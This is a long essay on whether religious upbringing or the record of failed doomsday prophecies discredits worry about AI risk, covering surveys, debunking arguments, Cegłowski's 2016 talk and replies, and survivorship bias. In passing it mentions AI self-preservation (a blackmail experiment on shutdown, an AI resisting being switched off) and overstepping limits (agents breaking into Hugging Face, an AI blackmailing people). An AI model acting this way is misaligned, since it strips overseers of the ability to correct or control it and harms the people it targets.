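The questionnaire measures five beliefs separately: how soon the end will come, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will, how much control the respondent has over it, and whether it will be good or bad. Each participant then considered one randomly assigned kind of global risk out of five and said how severe it was, how much of it they could tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action against it. The examples of extreme action in StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) include imposing martial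 law and spending a tenth of the country's GDP on the problem.

*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people who thought the end of the world was near saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme action. People who thought humans would cause the end also saw the risks as more severe. Those who thought God would cause it were less willing to support extreme action. Evangelicals and Muslims were the most likely to expect God to cause the end and to see it as a good thing. Nonreligious people thought the end was further off than the religious groups did.

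Religion could therefore affect worry in opposite ways. Among the Christian groups, evangelicals believed most strongly that the end was near and that God would bring it about. The first belief was associated with more alarm, and the second with less support for preventing the end. The researchers were puzzled that people who thought the end would be good were more willing than others to support extreme action against the risks.

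These patterns remained when Billet and colleagues controlled for neuroticism, political conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism. StudyFinds reports that beliefs about the end of the world explained roughly 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were. That is a lot for a survey of this kind, though it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

The study offers less evidence about AI in particular, because only about 280 participants would have considered technological risks, a category that combined AI with disinformation. It's also unclear which belief comes first. A woman with no interest in religion might read about AI and conclude that it will kill everyone by 2045. She would then say that the end is near, that humans will cause it and that technological risk is severe. Her answers would fit the pattern even though her view of AI produced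 her view of the end of the world. In UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, Billet says that apocalyptic narratives have consequences whether or not they are accurate, so he isn't using the survey to judge whether they are true.

*Beliefs about Human Extinction* (Tonn, 2009) reports a web survey in which 45% of almost 600 respondents believed that humans will become extinct. Many of them thought it could happen within 500 to 1,000 years, and others expected it to take 5,000 years or more. Secular people were more likely than Protestants to expect extinction. The belief was also more common among older people, people who thought humans have little control over their future, and people who found it easier to imagine possible futures.

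Torres used this survey to argue that believers will be complacent about extinction. The survey does count against the view that Protestant faith makes people expect extinction. But someone who thinks humans will eventually die out, as most species have, may see no danger from AI in this century.

Belief in an afterlife may also change how bad the end of the world seems rather than how likely it seems. *Belief in the immortal soul makes believers more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios* (Levesque, 2016) describes five studies comparing people who believe in literal immortality with people who believe only in symbolic immortality, such as living on through their work. Someone who accepts the idea of the world ending may sound calm about AI risk and still put its probability as high as Hinton does.

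### Growing up religious and being religious

These studies measured people's current religious beliefs, but the claim about AI risk is usually about their religious upbringing. This matters because many people who worry about AI risk have no religion. In LessWrong's 2016 survey of its members, 84% of those who answered held no religious views, but only 30% came from families without a religion. About half of the members must therefore have left a family religion, and we can learn very little about them from a study of current believers.

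Critics who mention religion may have any of three explanations in mind. AI may replace a faith that someone has lost. Early teaching about the end of the world may stay with a person for life, whatever they later believe. Or a person's present faith may make them uneasy about AI. Each predicts extra worry in different people:

| Background | AI replaces a lost faith | Early teaching persists | Present faith causes unease |
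|---|---|---|---|
| Grew up religious and still is | No | Yes | Yes |
| Grew up religious but left | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grew up without religion and converted | No | No | Yes |
| Never religious | No | No | No |

*God or the Machine?* is mainly relevant to the last column. To test the explanations in the other two, researchers would have to compare people who left a religion with people who never had one. If those who left were no more worried about AI, that would be evidence against both explanations.

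Nobody appears to have published this comparison for worry about AI, although rationalist surveys collect some of the data it would need. In LessWrong's *2022 Survey Results*, 55% of the 180 people who answered a question about their family's religion came from theist families, and fewer than half of those families were committed theists. Another 36% came from atheist or agnostic families. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which has many rationalist readers, surveyed 5,975 people in 2025, and *ACX Survey Results 2025* makes the answers of about 5,500 of them available for anyone to download and analyse.

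Even with the right questions, a survey of blog readers could mislead. If people read the blog either because they worry about AI or because they have left a religion and enjoy arguing about it, nearly all the readers who never had a religion would be there because they worry about AI. They would therefore look more worried than the readers who had left one, even if upbringing and worry were unrelated in the general population.

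Technology may also affect religion. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* reports that exposure to automation is associated with a loss of religion, and includes an experiment that supports the paper's explanation. If that explanation is right, an engineer's work might both weaken her faith and introduce her to the arguments about AI risk. Someone who knew only that she had lost her faith and then begun to worry about AI could easily assume that losing her faith caused the worry.

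### Why a list of names proves so little

Without survey data, a list of prominent people who worry about AI and grew up in a religion is weak evidence that upbringing explains the worry, because most people grew up in one, at least in the United States, where much of the dispute takes place. In Pew's Religious Landscape Study of 2023–24, about 80% of American adults said they were raised Christian. Only 10% of Americans had no religion as late as 2005, according to *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*.

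If 80% of Americans grew up Christian, there is a 68% chance that at least eight of ten randomly chosen Americans did, and an 11% chance that all ten did. A list of ten people who worry about AI and had Christian childhoods would be only mildly surprising even if the names were chosen at random, and people who make such lists don't choose names that way. Suppose fifty people are well known for worrying about AI, and only fifteen of them grew up in a religion. That is 30%, far below the national figure, which would suggest that people who worry about AI are unusually likely to have had secular childhoods. But a critic could still write a persuasive article about ten of the fifteen.

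The LessWrong figures suggest something similar. In 2022, 55% of respondents came from theist families, well below the proportion of Americans who grew up Christian. The comparison is rough, because the questions were different, some respondents live in other countries, and not everyone who reads LessWrong worries about AI. But it doesn't support the idea that the community consists mainly of people escaping from strict religious homes.

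The write-up of that survey includes a good warning about such inferences. All three respondents from one small category of Christians gave odds of at least 1% to a proposition about lizard people. The organiser points out that three people don't show much, and warns readers against the "confusion of the inverse". This means mistaking the proportion of people with a belief who have a certain background for the proportion of people with that background who have the belief. For example, hardly any drivers rob banks, even though nearly all bank robbers can drive.

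A real effect of upbringing could be hard to see in a list of people who worry about AI. Suppose that 80% of the population grew up religious, and that 30% of them worry about AI, compared with 20% of everyone else (the 30% and 20% are invented). Then 86% of the worried and 78% of the unworried grew up religious. Someone who studied only the worried would be struck by the 86% and might never learn that the figure for the whole population is 80%.

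Such an effect would explain little about any one person's worry. On the same numbers, 20 of every 30 worried people with religious childhoods would have worried anyway, assuming that the upbringing causes the whole difference and never makes anyone less worried. A critic who told all 30 "you only believe that because of your upbringing" would therefore be wrong about 20 of them.

"Religious" is also a broad category. Many churches say little about when the world will end, and even evangelicals differ. Pew Research Center found that about seven in ten evangelicals either aren't sure whether Jesus will return in their lifetime or think he probably or definitely won't. An earlier Pew poll, which Torres cites, found that 58% of white evangelicals thought he would probably or definitely return by 2050, so the results may depend heavily on the question asked. Someone who wants to explain worry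 by a childhood spent waiting for the end of the world needs to know what the child's family believed, not just that they went to church.

### What an anthropologist saw

Surveys can't show how people use religious ideas when they talk about AI. Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, sees the idea of a god-like AI as a form of implicit religiosity, meaning religious patterns of thought in people who may not consider themselves religious. She also thinks we absorb stories about AI's power from the many images that market it as all-powerful. If so, an adult could get the idea of a god-like AI from advertisements, whatever their parents had taught them.

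Her fieldwork included a two-day transhumanist conference of about sixty people at a British university and discussions on LessWrong. Speakers at the conference hoped that technology would end suffering and death. In a session for newcomers, she suggested that the group's search for the ultimate basis of goodness sounded rather like religious talk about God, and met with a strong denial. The denial doesn't settle the question, because people can borrow religious ideas without noticing, but an observer looking for religious patterns may also find them too easily.

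She studied the reaction on LessWrong to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a member posted there in 2010. It imagines a future superintelligence that punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't help to create it. Yudkowsky banned discussion of it and said the post had done some readers psychological harm. Some members compared the thought experiment to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God in case he exists, and others said they had first heard similar ideas in Sunday school.

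A questionnaire would probably have missed the last remark. It suggests that a few members did connect their religious childhoods with a frightening idea about AI. Sunday school may have prepared them to fear the basilisk, or it may have helped them recognise a kind of threat they had already learned to dismiss. The basilisk is also a poor guide to worry about AI risk in general, because the usual arguments concern losing control of AI and don't require anyone to be punished.

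Her own explanation of anxiety about AI doesn't depend on a religious childhood. The anthropologist Mary Douglas explained ideas of pollution as a reaction to "matter out of place", such as soil on a carpet. By analogy, AI may disturb people because they perceive a mind where they don't expect one. The conference and the forum are examples of hope and despair, so we can't infer from them how common either feeling is among people who think about AI.

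### Whether an accident of upbringing undermines a belief

Better data might show that people who grew up expecting the end of the world worry more about AI. The critic would still need the epistemic premise, which philosophers have found surprisingly hard to defend.

In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), the philosopher G. A. Cohen describes choosing Oxford over Harvard for his graduate work. Philosophers at Oxford generally accepted a distinction between analytic truths, which are true because of what the words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which also depend on how the world is. Philosophers at Harvard, where W. V. Quine had attacked the distinction, generally rejected it. Cohen noticed that most philosophers of his generation held the view that was common where they had studied. He accepted the distinction himself but admitted that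 he would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard, even though where he studied is not evidence about whether the distinction holds.

Applied to AI, the argument that seems to follow from such cases is:

1. You think AI is dangerous because of how you grew up, and you wouldn't think so if you had grown up differently.
2. How you grew up has no connection with whether AI is dangerous.
3. A belief that depends on something unconnected with its truth is unjustified.
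4. So your belief that AI is dangerous is unjustified.

This is a debunking argument, and its conclusion is more modest than the claim that AI is safe. Some debunking arguments succeed. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. If you discover that someone slipped you this pill, and you know of no other source for your belief, you should stop relying on the belief until you have looked it up, even though it happens to be true.

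Upbringing seldom works like the pill, however. Suppose a girl learns at school that the Earth is billions of years old, and later studies the evidence from radioactive decay. In a different family, she would have been taught that the Earth is six thousand years old and might never have studied geology. Her belief depends on an accident of birth that has no connection with the age of the Earth, but it's still justified, because the accident gave her access to evidence. Step 3 is therefore false as it stands. To repair it, a critic has to show that an upbringing distorted someone's judgement of the evidence, which is much harder than showing that it influenced what they believe.

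In "You Just Believe That Because…" (2010), Roger White considers several ways to repair this kind of challenge, and doubts that the origin of a belief does much to undermine it by itself. He thinks that when such a challenge has force, it is often because of something else, such as disagreement. In Cohen's case, the troubling fact may be that equally able philosophers considered the same arguments and came to the opposite conclusion. That would be just as troubling if they had all gone to one university and nobody knew why they disagreed. If White is right, learning that people who worry about AI had different childhoods from people who don't adds little to the already familiar fact that they disagree.

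Katia Vavova gives origins a somewhat larger role in "Irrelevant Influences" (2018). She argues that you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason, meaning reason that doesn't rely on that belief, to think you are mistaken. She rejects the stricter demand that you have independent reason to think you are reliable. Nobody could meet that demand for their most basic beliefs, such as that their senses are generally reliable, so it would lead to doubt about everything.

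Two invented cases show what her principle would mean for AI. Ruth's church taught her that each new technology was a sign of the end. She remembers expecting disaster from barcodes, the year 2000 computer bug and then mobile phones, and now she expects it from AI. She has good reason to suspect that she is too easily alarmed, and she can recognise this without deciding whether AI is dangerous. David also had a religious childhood, but he has read only that people with such childhoods are more likely to worry about AI. That difference can show that upbringing influences how much people worry, but it gives him no reason to think he is wrong, because it could just as well mean that everyone else worries too little.

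David would have a reason like Ruth's only if someone found that people with his background make predictable mistakes about questions with known answers. For example, researchers could ask people from different backgrounds to estimate the chance of a recession, an epidemic or a bank failure within a year. If events that David's group gave a 20% chance happened only 10% of the time, while other people's estimates were accurate, he would have some reason to lower his estimate for AI, though an error about recessions might not carry over to superintelligence. The studies of religion described above don't provide this evidence, because they measured differences in attitude rather than errors.

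Miriam Schoenfield's "Permission to Believe" (2014) defends permissivism, the view that the same evidence can allow more than one reasonable conclusion. On this view, Cohen could admit that he would have rejected the distinction at Harvard and still keep his belief, because he would have been reasonable in either place. White had objected to permissivism in an earlier paper. He argued that if the evidence really allowed both conclusions, you could skip weighing it and take a pill that gave you one or the other at random.

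Permissivism is more plausible for some disagreements about AI than for others. Two careful people could perhaps reasonably draw estimates of 5% and 15% from the same evidence because one was brought up to be a little more cautious. The same evidence is much less likely to permit both Yampolskiy's 99% and LeCun's figure of less than 1%. Someone at one of these extremes who discovered that a different childhood would have led them to the other couldn't dismiss the discovery so easily.

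### The critic had an upbringing too

A debunking argument based on upbringing can also be applied to the critic who makes it. Alvin Plantinga, a Christian philosopher, made this point against religious pluralists, who hold that no single religion has the whole truth. He conceded that he would probably have had different beliefs if he had been born to Muslim parents in Morocco. But he replied that a pluralist born in medieval France probably wouldn't have been a pluralist, and that it hardly follows that pluralism is unjustified.

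This parity objection also applies to AI. An unworried engineer may have had parents who thought that every problem had a technical solution. Another may have learned as a child that God would never let humanity die out, which is Torres's explanation for religious unconcern. Many people grew up in peaceful places and may find a catastrophe hard to imagine for that reason. If step 3 of the debunking argument were true, their calm would be as unjustified as anyone's fear. The critic's belief in step 3 would also be in doubt, since people tend to acquire views like that from their philosophy teachers.

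Professional training raises the same problem. A student who spends five years in a laboratory where everyone treats AI systems as tools will probably come to see them that way, while one who spends those years among people working on alignment probably won't. The choice of laboratory isn't evidence about whether AI systems acquire goals. Professional training is closer to Cohen's situation than a religious upbringing is, and it may matter more, because students also learn during it which arguments to take seriously.

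The objection doesn't make the worried person's belief more reliable, just as a drunk witness doesn't become more reliable because another witness is also drunk. It may mean that both sides should be less confident. But some backgrounds are more informative than others. A volcanologist's daughter probably picked up mostly true beliefs about volcanoes at home. If one side could show that its background had taught it about AI in the same way, it could keep its confidence while the other side lost some. Training in machine learning does teach people about AI, but both sides include people with excellent training.

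Critics who leave the question of AI risk open can fairly reply that they have no view of their own to debunk. But a critic who says that people worried about AI are only repeating what they heard as children, and then tells governments to ignore them, is relying on a low estimate of the risk, an estimate that also has psychological and social causes.

An opinion deserves extra attention when the person's temperament or background would have predicted the opposite. This is true of a nervous expert who sees no danger, and it would have been true of a Harvard graduate who accepted Cohen's distinction. It also applies to someone who grew up expecting the end of the world and now finds AI risk negligible, and to an engineer who trained among the unworried and became worried. Bengio is an example of the latter, if his earlier lack of concern was typical of his field. But the extra weight depends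 on how the change came about. A person who leaves one close-knit community for another may have adopted the new group's opinion of AI much as they once adopted the old group's beliefs about God.

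## The comparison with failed predictions of the end of the world

For many centuries people have predicted that the world was about to end, and they have been wrong. Warnings about AI may therefore sound familiar even to a critic who knows nothing about the people making them. If these warnings are more of the same, they deserve the same scepticism, regardless of who makes them or why.

### An argument from the track record

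Briggs (2022), in *The AI messiah*, put this argument to effective altruists on their forum. He imagines a stranger who says that God is coming to Earth, perhaps in 200 years but perhaps in 20. The stranger warns that we will all die or suffer something worse unless we prepare, but says that if we do, we will have heaven on Earth and our descendants may spread across the galaxy. Briggs thinks most arguments for spending heavily on AI alignment have this form. Because every past claim of this form has been wrong, he gives such arguments almost no weight.

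In full, the argument is:

1. Warnings about AI resemble earlier predictions that the world would soon end or be transformed.
2. Those predictions have all failed.
3. Claims that resemble one another in this way are about equally reliable.
4. So, before looking at the details, we should think the warnings about AI are very unlikely to be true.

This is called taking the outside view, or judging a claim by the track record of similar claims instead of its own details. It's often sensible. If a builder promises to finish a kitchen in six weeks, but his last ten kitchens each took twelve, the customer should expect to wait about twelve, even if she can find nothing wrong with his schedule.

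The argument from failed predictions isn't an ad hominem, because it would be just as strong if the warning came in an unsigned letter. The track record also helps a listener decide what probability to start from, which an explanation of someone's motives can't do. Learning that Maria would have feared AI anyway only returns him to the probability he had before he heard her warning.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next prediction of the end of the world is right. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule puts the chance that it will happen next time at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 100 failed predictions, that chance is 1 in 102, or about 1%. After 1,000, it is about 0.1%. But the rule assumes that the trials are alike and that the failures are independent. A hundred preachers who calculated the date from the Book of Revelation were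 all using one method, so their failures mostly show that this method doesn't work.

### Cegłowski's objections to the argument itself

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave a well-known version of the comparison in a talk in Zagreb on 29 October 2016, which he published on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016). He starts with the physicists who asked in 1945 whether the first atomic bomb could set the atmosphere on fire by making nitrogen nuclei fuse. They calculated that there was a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski calls their concern legitimate, and says they could trust the answer because the laws involved were fairly well understood.

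Cegłowski then sets out the case for worry in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Minds exist and are made of ordinary matter, far cleverer ones may be possible, and computers can still improve a lot. An artificial mind would work at electronic speed and, whatever its goals, would try to improve itself. Cegłowski illustrates this with a deliberate caricature in which a robot built to tell jokes improves itself over a weekend and becomes so funny that humanity dies laughing.

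Cegłowski then raises eleven objections. In some, he questions whether intelligence brings power. He points out that Stephen Hawking couldn't talk a cat into a carrier, and that Australian troops with machine guns lost to emus in the 1930s. Intel's best engineers couldn't make a chip on a desert island, he argues, because much of what we call intelligence belongs to a whole civilisation. On motives, he argues that a complex mind would probably have complex goals, and that the cleverest person he ever met spent his time playing World of Warcraft. He also doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that anyone could maximise.

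One of his objections gives anyone who accepts it, and who thinks superintelligence is possible, more reason to worry. He says people can't even build a secure webcam, so they won't manage to program flawless ethics into a superintelligence at the first attempt.

Matthew Gray's 2017 *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, published by MIRI, which Soares now heads, answers the talk point by point. Gray says an AI without a body could hire someone online to catch the cat, and that people are easier to persuade, pay or blackmail than cats are. He allows that an AI could be as unambitious as the roommate, but sees little benefit in building one. He also corrects the talk's account of Bostrom, who claims only that self-improvement would help with many goals, not that every intelligent system would want it.

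Several of Cegłowski's technical claims are now out of date. He expected an AI to need a long childhood among humans, perhaps lasting decades. Gray could already cite AlphaGo as a counterexample. When the program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it had probably played about as many games as Lee, but it was about two years old and he was 33. Language models have since acquired much broader abilities from months of training on text.

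Cegłowski was right that progress came from training fairly simple neural networks on huge amounts of data. He also said a trained network could be improved only by retraining it on more data, but developers now improve networks by rewarding correct solutions or giving them longer to reason. AI systems also write software for AI research, which weakens his comparison of an AI to a surgeon who can't operate on his own brain. People still direct that research, so an AI that improves itself out of human control over a weekend remains a prediction.

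He pictured an AI "sitting on a server somewhere, lacking agency in the world", which doesn't describe agents like those that broke into Hugging Face. He also called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", impossible to test with the technology of the time. Researchers can now test how models react to the prospect of being shut down, as in the blackmail experiment that Wilcox cited. His objections about motives and the limits of intelligence haven't become outdated in the same way, and people still argue about both.

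### The "outside argument" and "Religion 2.0"

Cegłowski thinks people should hesitate even if they find the case for AI risk convincing. He imagines visitors in robes and beads who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour their case seems irrefutable, but all your experience indicates that they belong to a cult. He has felt this kind of conviction himself. He used to listen to a radio show about the paranormal while driving home through Vermont at night, and sometimes he pulled over, sure that aliens were about to abduct him.

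He borrows a remedy from the blogger Scott Alexander, who calls it epistemic learned helplessness. As a young man, Alexander found every crackpot history he read convincing, and then every rebuttal. The histories contradicted one another, so he concluded that he couldn't trust his own sense of being convinced. This is good advice for anyone who would find an argument convincing whether or not its conclusion was true. Their being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it isn't evidence for the conclusion, so it makes sense for them to rely on the track record instead.

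Much of what Idle Words calls the outside argument is about what believing in superintelligence does to people, not about a track record. Cegłowski says that believers multiply tiny probabilities by enormous numbers until poverty and malaria seem trivial. He also says that rich men decide to take over the world before a machine does, and that some start to behave like the scheming AI they imagine, which he calls "AI cosplay". A belief can be bad for people and still be true, though these effects may be good reasons to dislike Silicon Valley. Gray replies that nobody should set the budget for nuclear security by how much they like the temperament of Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

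Cegłowski makes a different argument in the part called "Religion 2.0", where he says that belief in the singularity is a form of religion in which people imagine building God instead of believing in him from the start. In his account, the machine is all-powerful, all-knowing and either benevolent or the Devil, there is no time to lose, and its followers need money. He counts four ways it offers immortality. In this way, he says, "even committed atheists can rationalize their way into the comforts of faith." This is an origin explanation, and the comfort people get from the prophecy is no reason to expect it to fail, though the failure of earlier prophecies is some reason.

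Cegłowski's story about the atomic bomb also fits badly with the outside view. In 1945 someone could have pointed out that the world had never ended before and skipped the calculation. That person would have been right, but Cegłowski admires the physicists who did the calculation. He would probably answer that nobody can do such a calculation for AI, because he thinks we understand minds about as well as alchemists understood chemistry. If so, we should distrust both confident predictions of doom and confident reassurance.

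### The Wright brothers

Gray doubts that we can learn much about the outside world by studying only human psychology. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, and anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost the bet. You had to know something about physics and engineering to win it.

He concedes to Cegłowski that looking weird or crankish counts against an idea, but only until you have heard the arguments. After that, he says, the idea's appearance is no longer evidence. Religion and medicine, for instance, both promise to heal the sick, and you have to look at their arguments and results to find out which can. This assumes that the listener can tell good arguments from bad ones, and Alexander doubted that he himself could.

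The Wright brothers are a weaker example than they seem, because someone who bet against every would-be aviator up to 1903 would have won nearly every time. Gray's better point is that this strategy will always miss the first event of any kind. If the plant breeder Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, anyone taking the outside view would have rejected the prediction, since hardly anyone in history had saved that many. Missing a first event doesn't matter much when people can easily try again, but they can't after extinction.

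This means a warning can be worth examining even if its starting probability is low, but it doesn't make any particular warning more likely to be true, because most people who expect to save a billion lives are wrong. A 1% chance of extinction would justify a lot of checking, but one chance in a trillion would not, and in that case Cegłowski is right to complain about enormous numbers.

### What a likeness to religion can show

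The historian of ideas Moynihan, in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, accepts that the debate over AI has religious roots but finds them on both sides. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit who believed that intelligence would eventually leave humanity behind, was a forerunner of people who want to accelerate AI even if it replaces us. The fear of an unaligned superintelligence resembles a late medieval fear of a God whose absolute power no moral rule could restrain. If both sides have religious roots, those roots can't count against only one of them.

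Moynihan draws on an older debate about whether modern ideas are religion in disguise. In 1949 the philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress was illegitimate because it was really Christian eschatology. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that Christianity had taught people to expect history to have a direction, and that the idea of progress filled the gap left when the apocalypse failed to arrive. He thought the idea was reasonable in itself, but that people were tempted to stretch it to answer questions that only religion had promised to answer.

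Moynihan thinks something similar may be happening with AI. He calls the risks very real, but suspects that the hope that an aligned AI will give a final, perfect answer to everything is left over from religion. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) describes a similar dream, in which technology mends a broken world and frees the mind from the body. The likeness to religion is therefore a stronger reason to doubt a promise to abolish death than to doubt the claim that an AI might resist being switched off.

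He also distinguishes extinction from apocalypse. An apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, whereas after an extinction the universe carries on with nobody left to care about right and wrong. The failure of prophecies about a day of judgement therefore tells us less about extinction than we might assume from the vocabulary they share. *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats* adds that utopian and apocalyptic habits of thought can lead people to underestimate catastrophic risks as well as overestimate them.

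Briggs later took seriously another explanation of the likeness, in a comment on the forum post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*. The danger may be real but so strange that nobody knows how to describe it, so people fall back on the Christian stories they already know. If that is right, we'd hear about a messiah whether or not the danger was real.

### Which past claims to compare

Warnings about AI resemble many kinds of past claims, which have very different track records. One reader answered Briggs with three examples: a physicist who says in 1942 that atomic weapons are coming, a doctor who warns in January 2020 that a new disease could kill millions, and an Aztec ruler in 1519 who ignores reports of strangers in giant boats because his priests have always been wrong. The reader chose these cases because the danger was real, so they show that such warnings can be right but not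 how often they are. Briggs replied that he meant only claims about a godlike being who brings heaven to the prepared and death to everyone else. Those claims have a terrible record, but grouping claims by their plot ignores the evidence behind them.

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a post by an undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies, tries to compare the methods behind apocalyptic predictions as well as their stories. It groups AI researchers with evangelical prophets and treats climate scientists separately, because climate science has a good record of prediction. In one review of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000, all correctly predicted warming and 10 matched the observed rate. But AI researchers have often promised too much. A 1973 British report found widespread disappointment in the field, and Japan's $850 million Fifth Generation Project fizzled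 out in 1992.

Someone who had worked on climate for almost ten years called this comparison unfair. Climate science has made many correct intermediate predictions, but so have people who forecast the speed of AI progress, and the predicted catastrophe has not yet happened in either case. Another reader noted that recent forecasts about AI had often been too cautious, and the student conceded that this made AI risk somewhat more credible. The old failed predictions were also about how soon AI would become powerful, not whether it would then be safe.

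A third reader asked whether the person who proposed the greenhouse effect in 1824, long before anyone measured any warming, was more a prophet than a scientist. A theory can indeed be sound before it has a track record, but theories about the goals of future AI systems have much less support than the physics of heat.

Perhaps the best reference class for a sceptic is past predictions that technology would destroy civilisation, which Ben Landau-Taylor discusses in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a 2026 essay in Palladium. He dates the first popular ones to the years after the First World War. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, chiefly through attacks from the air. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's people, which Landau-Taylor says is roughly the share killed in the Thirty Years'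 War. Later generations feared radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources and global warming.

Landau-Taylor sees the same pattern in each case. Thinkers describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. People who popularise the idea leave out the caveats and predict that it will happen within a decade or two. After 20 or 30 years most people lose interest, although nobody has refuted the original argument. He thinks AI is the latest case, and that the mistake is always to assume that something possible in principle will happen soon.

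These predictions are much more like AI warnings than religious prophecies are, but not all of them simply failed. Landau-Taylor credits some of the interwar forecasters with foreseeing that air forces would bomb cities, though they were wrong about whether civilisation would survive it. The prediction that a full nuclear war would end civilisation hasn't failed, because nobody has fought one. Landau-Taylor also accepts that technology becomes more destructive over time. If so, we have mostly survived weaker technologies, which is a less reliable guide to whether we will survive stronger ones.

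A worried person could choose another class, cases where experts said that a technology would never work. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine", 12 years before Hiroshima. But people remember this remark because it was wrong, and forget the many times experts correctly said that someone's perpetual motion machine wouldn't work.

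### Warnings that people acted on

People have prevented some predicted disasters by heeding the warnings. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed to start phasing them out. Palladium mentions replacing them as one of the problems that industrial society has solved, but society solved it because scientists had raised the alarm. In a simple list of predictions and outcomes, the ozone disaster would count as a failed prediction. But the chemists had said the damage would occur if people kept using these chemicals, and people stopped using them.

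A cult leader can also say, when the predicted doomsday doesn't come, that her followers' prayers prevented it. The ozone case is different because scientists measured the thinning over Antarctica and could check that the chemicals became rarer after the ban. This excuse works less well for *The Population Bomb*, which predicted mass starvation in the 1970s. Better farming helped to prevent the famines, but Borlaug had begun breeding his wheat more than 20 years before the book came out in 1968.

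Warnings about AI are often conditional too. Soares wants governments to halt development. If they did and nothing terrible followed, a critic could add his warning to the list of failed predictions. Soares couldn't fairly call it a success either, unless there were independent signs that the danger had been growing. People who worry about AI could help by saying in advance what they expect to see before a catastrophe, so that others can check their method while there is still time.

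### Nobody survives to record a correct prediction

Nobody would be alive to look back on a correct prediction of human extinction, so the only past predictions anyone could find are failed ones. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* concludes that, for all we know, "doomsday preachers may be great at their job".

Researchers had already studied this problem for natural disasters. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a toy model to argue that we tend to underestimate the risk of catastrophe. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* points out that observers can only find that their own species has survived, and proposes an upper limit, free of this bias, on the frequency of cosmic disasters.

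The mathematics is simple. Suppose a catastrophe had probability *P* of happening at some time in the past, and our ancestors would have survived it with probability *Q*. The probability that people alive today will find one in their past is then:

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If a catastrophe had a 50% chance of happening and humanity had a 10% chance of surviving it, then given that humanity survived, the probability that the catastrophe happened is about 9%. If nobody could have survived it, that probability is zero, however likely the catastrophe was beforehand.

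One of the post's readers accepted the formula but not the conclusion, and gave an example. People toss a biased coin many times, and each has a blue tile that may turn red if they get heads. Those whose tiles are still blue will, on average, have had fewer heads than expected given the bias. They should still estimate the bias by counting heads, because tiles are also more likely to stay blue when the coin seldom lands heads. The reader asked why being alive should be different from having a blue tile. The author answered that you can see a red tile but can't observe your own extinction. The reader agreed that this was a difference but didn't see why it should change the estimate. Philosophers still disagree about such cases.

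Most of Briggs's argument holds whoever is right. Baldwin's air war, a famine or the arrival of a messiah would have left people alive to confirm the prediction, so when these things didn't happen, the predictions really did fail. Every prophet can also use the survivorship argument equally well, including Cegłowski's visitors in robes. It may be a reason not to treat humanity's survival as evidence of safety, but it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous.

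### From a starting probability to an answer

A reader who has chosen a comparison class still has to consider the evidence about AI. The table shows how three starting probabilities change when the evidence is 10, 100 or 1,000 times more likely if the risk is real than if it isn't. The figures are illustrations, not estimates.

| Starting probability | Likelihood ratio of 10 | Likelihood ratio of 100 | Likelihood ratio of 1,000 |
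|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |

The choice of class matters. With a ratio of 10, someone who compares AI warnings to a thousand failed prophecies ends up at about 1%, while someone who starts at 10% ends up above 50%. This is a good reason to try more than one class and to be suspicious of an answer that depends on a single one.

The record of failed predictions should also lower someone's estimate only once. Briggs notes that effective altruists pledge money, hold gatherings and discuss key texts, much as churches do. Someone who has already lowered their estimate because AI warnings sound like prophecy shouldn't lower it again for each new resemblance. And people who started with a probability so close to zero that no realistic evidence could raise it would have ignored the physicist in 1942 as well.

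Evidence can also lower the probability. Suppose one reader starts at 1% and finds evidence that is 100 times as likely if AI is dangerous, which raises her estimate to about 50%. Another starts at 10% but learns something that is ten times as likely if AI is safe, perhaps that people can reliably correct advanced systems, which lowers his estimate to about 1%. He started out more worried than she did and is now much less worried, because of what each of them learned about AI.

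## What research on motivated reasoning shows

Two people can read the same evidence about AI and disagree about what it shows. Critics often blame this on motivated reasoning, in which wanting to reach a conclusion affects how someone looks for or weighs evidence. Psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly using questions about American politics. They have good evidence that it happens, but it's hard to separate the effects of what people want to be true from the effects of what they already believe.

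### Wanting a conclusion and expecting it

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) defines a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of reasoning. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer. Critics who attribute a belief about AI to fear or money are saying that the believer has a directional goal.

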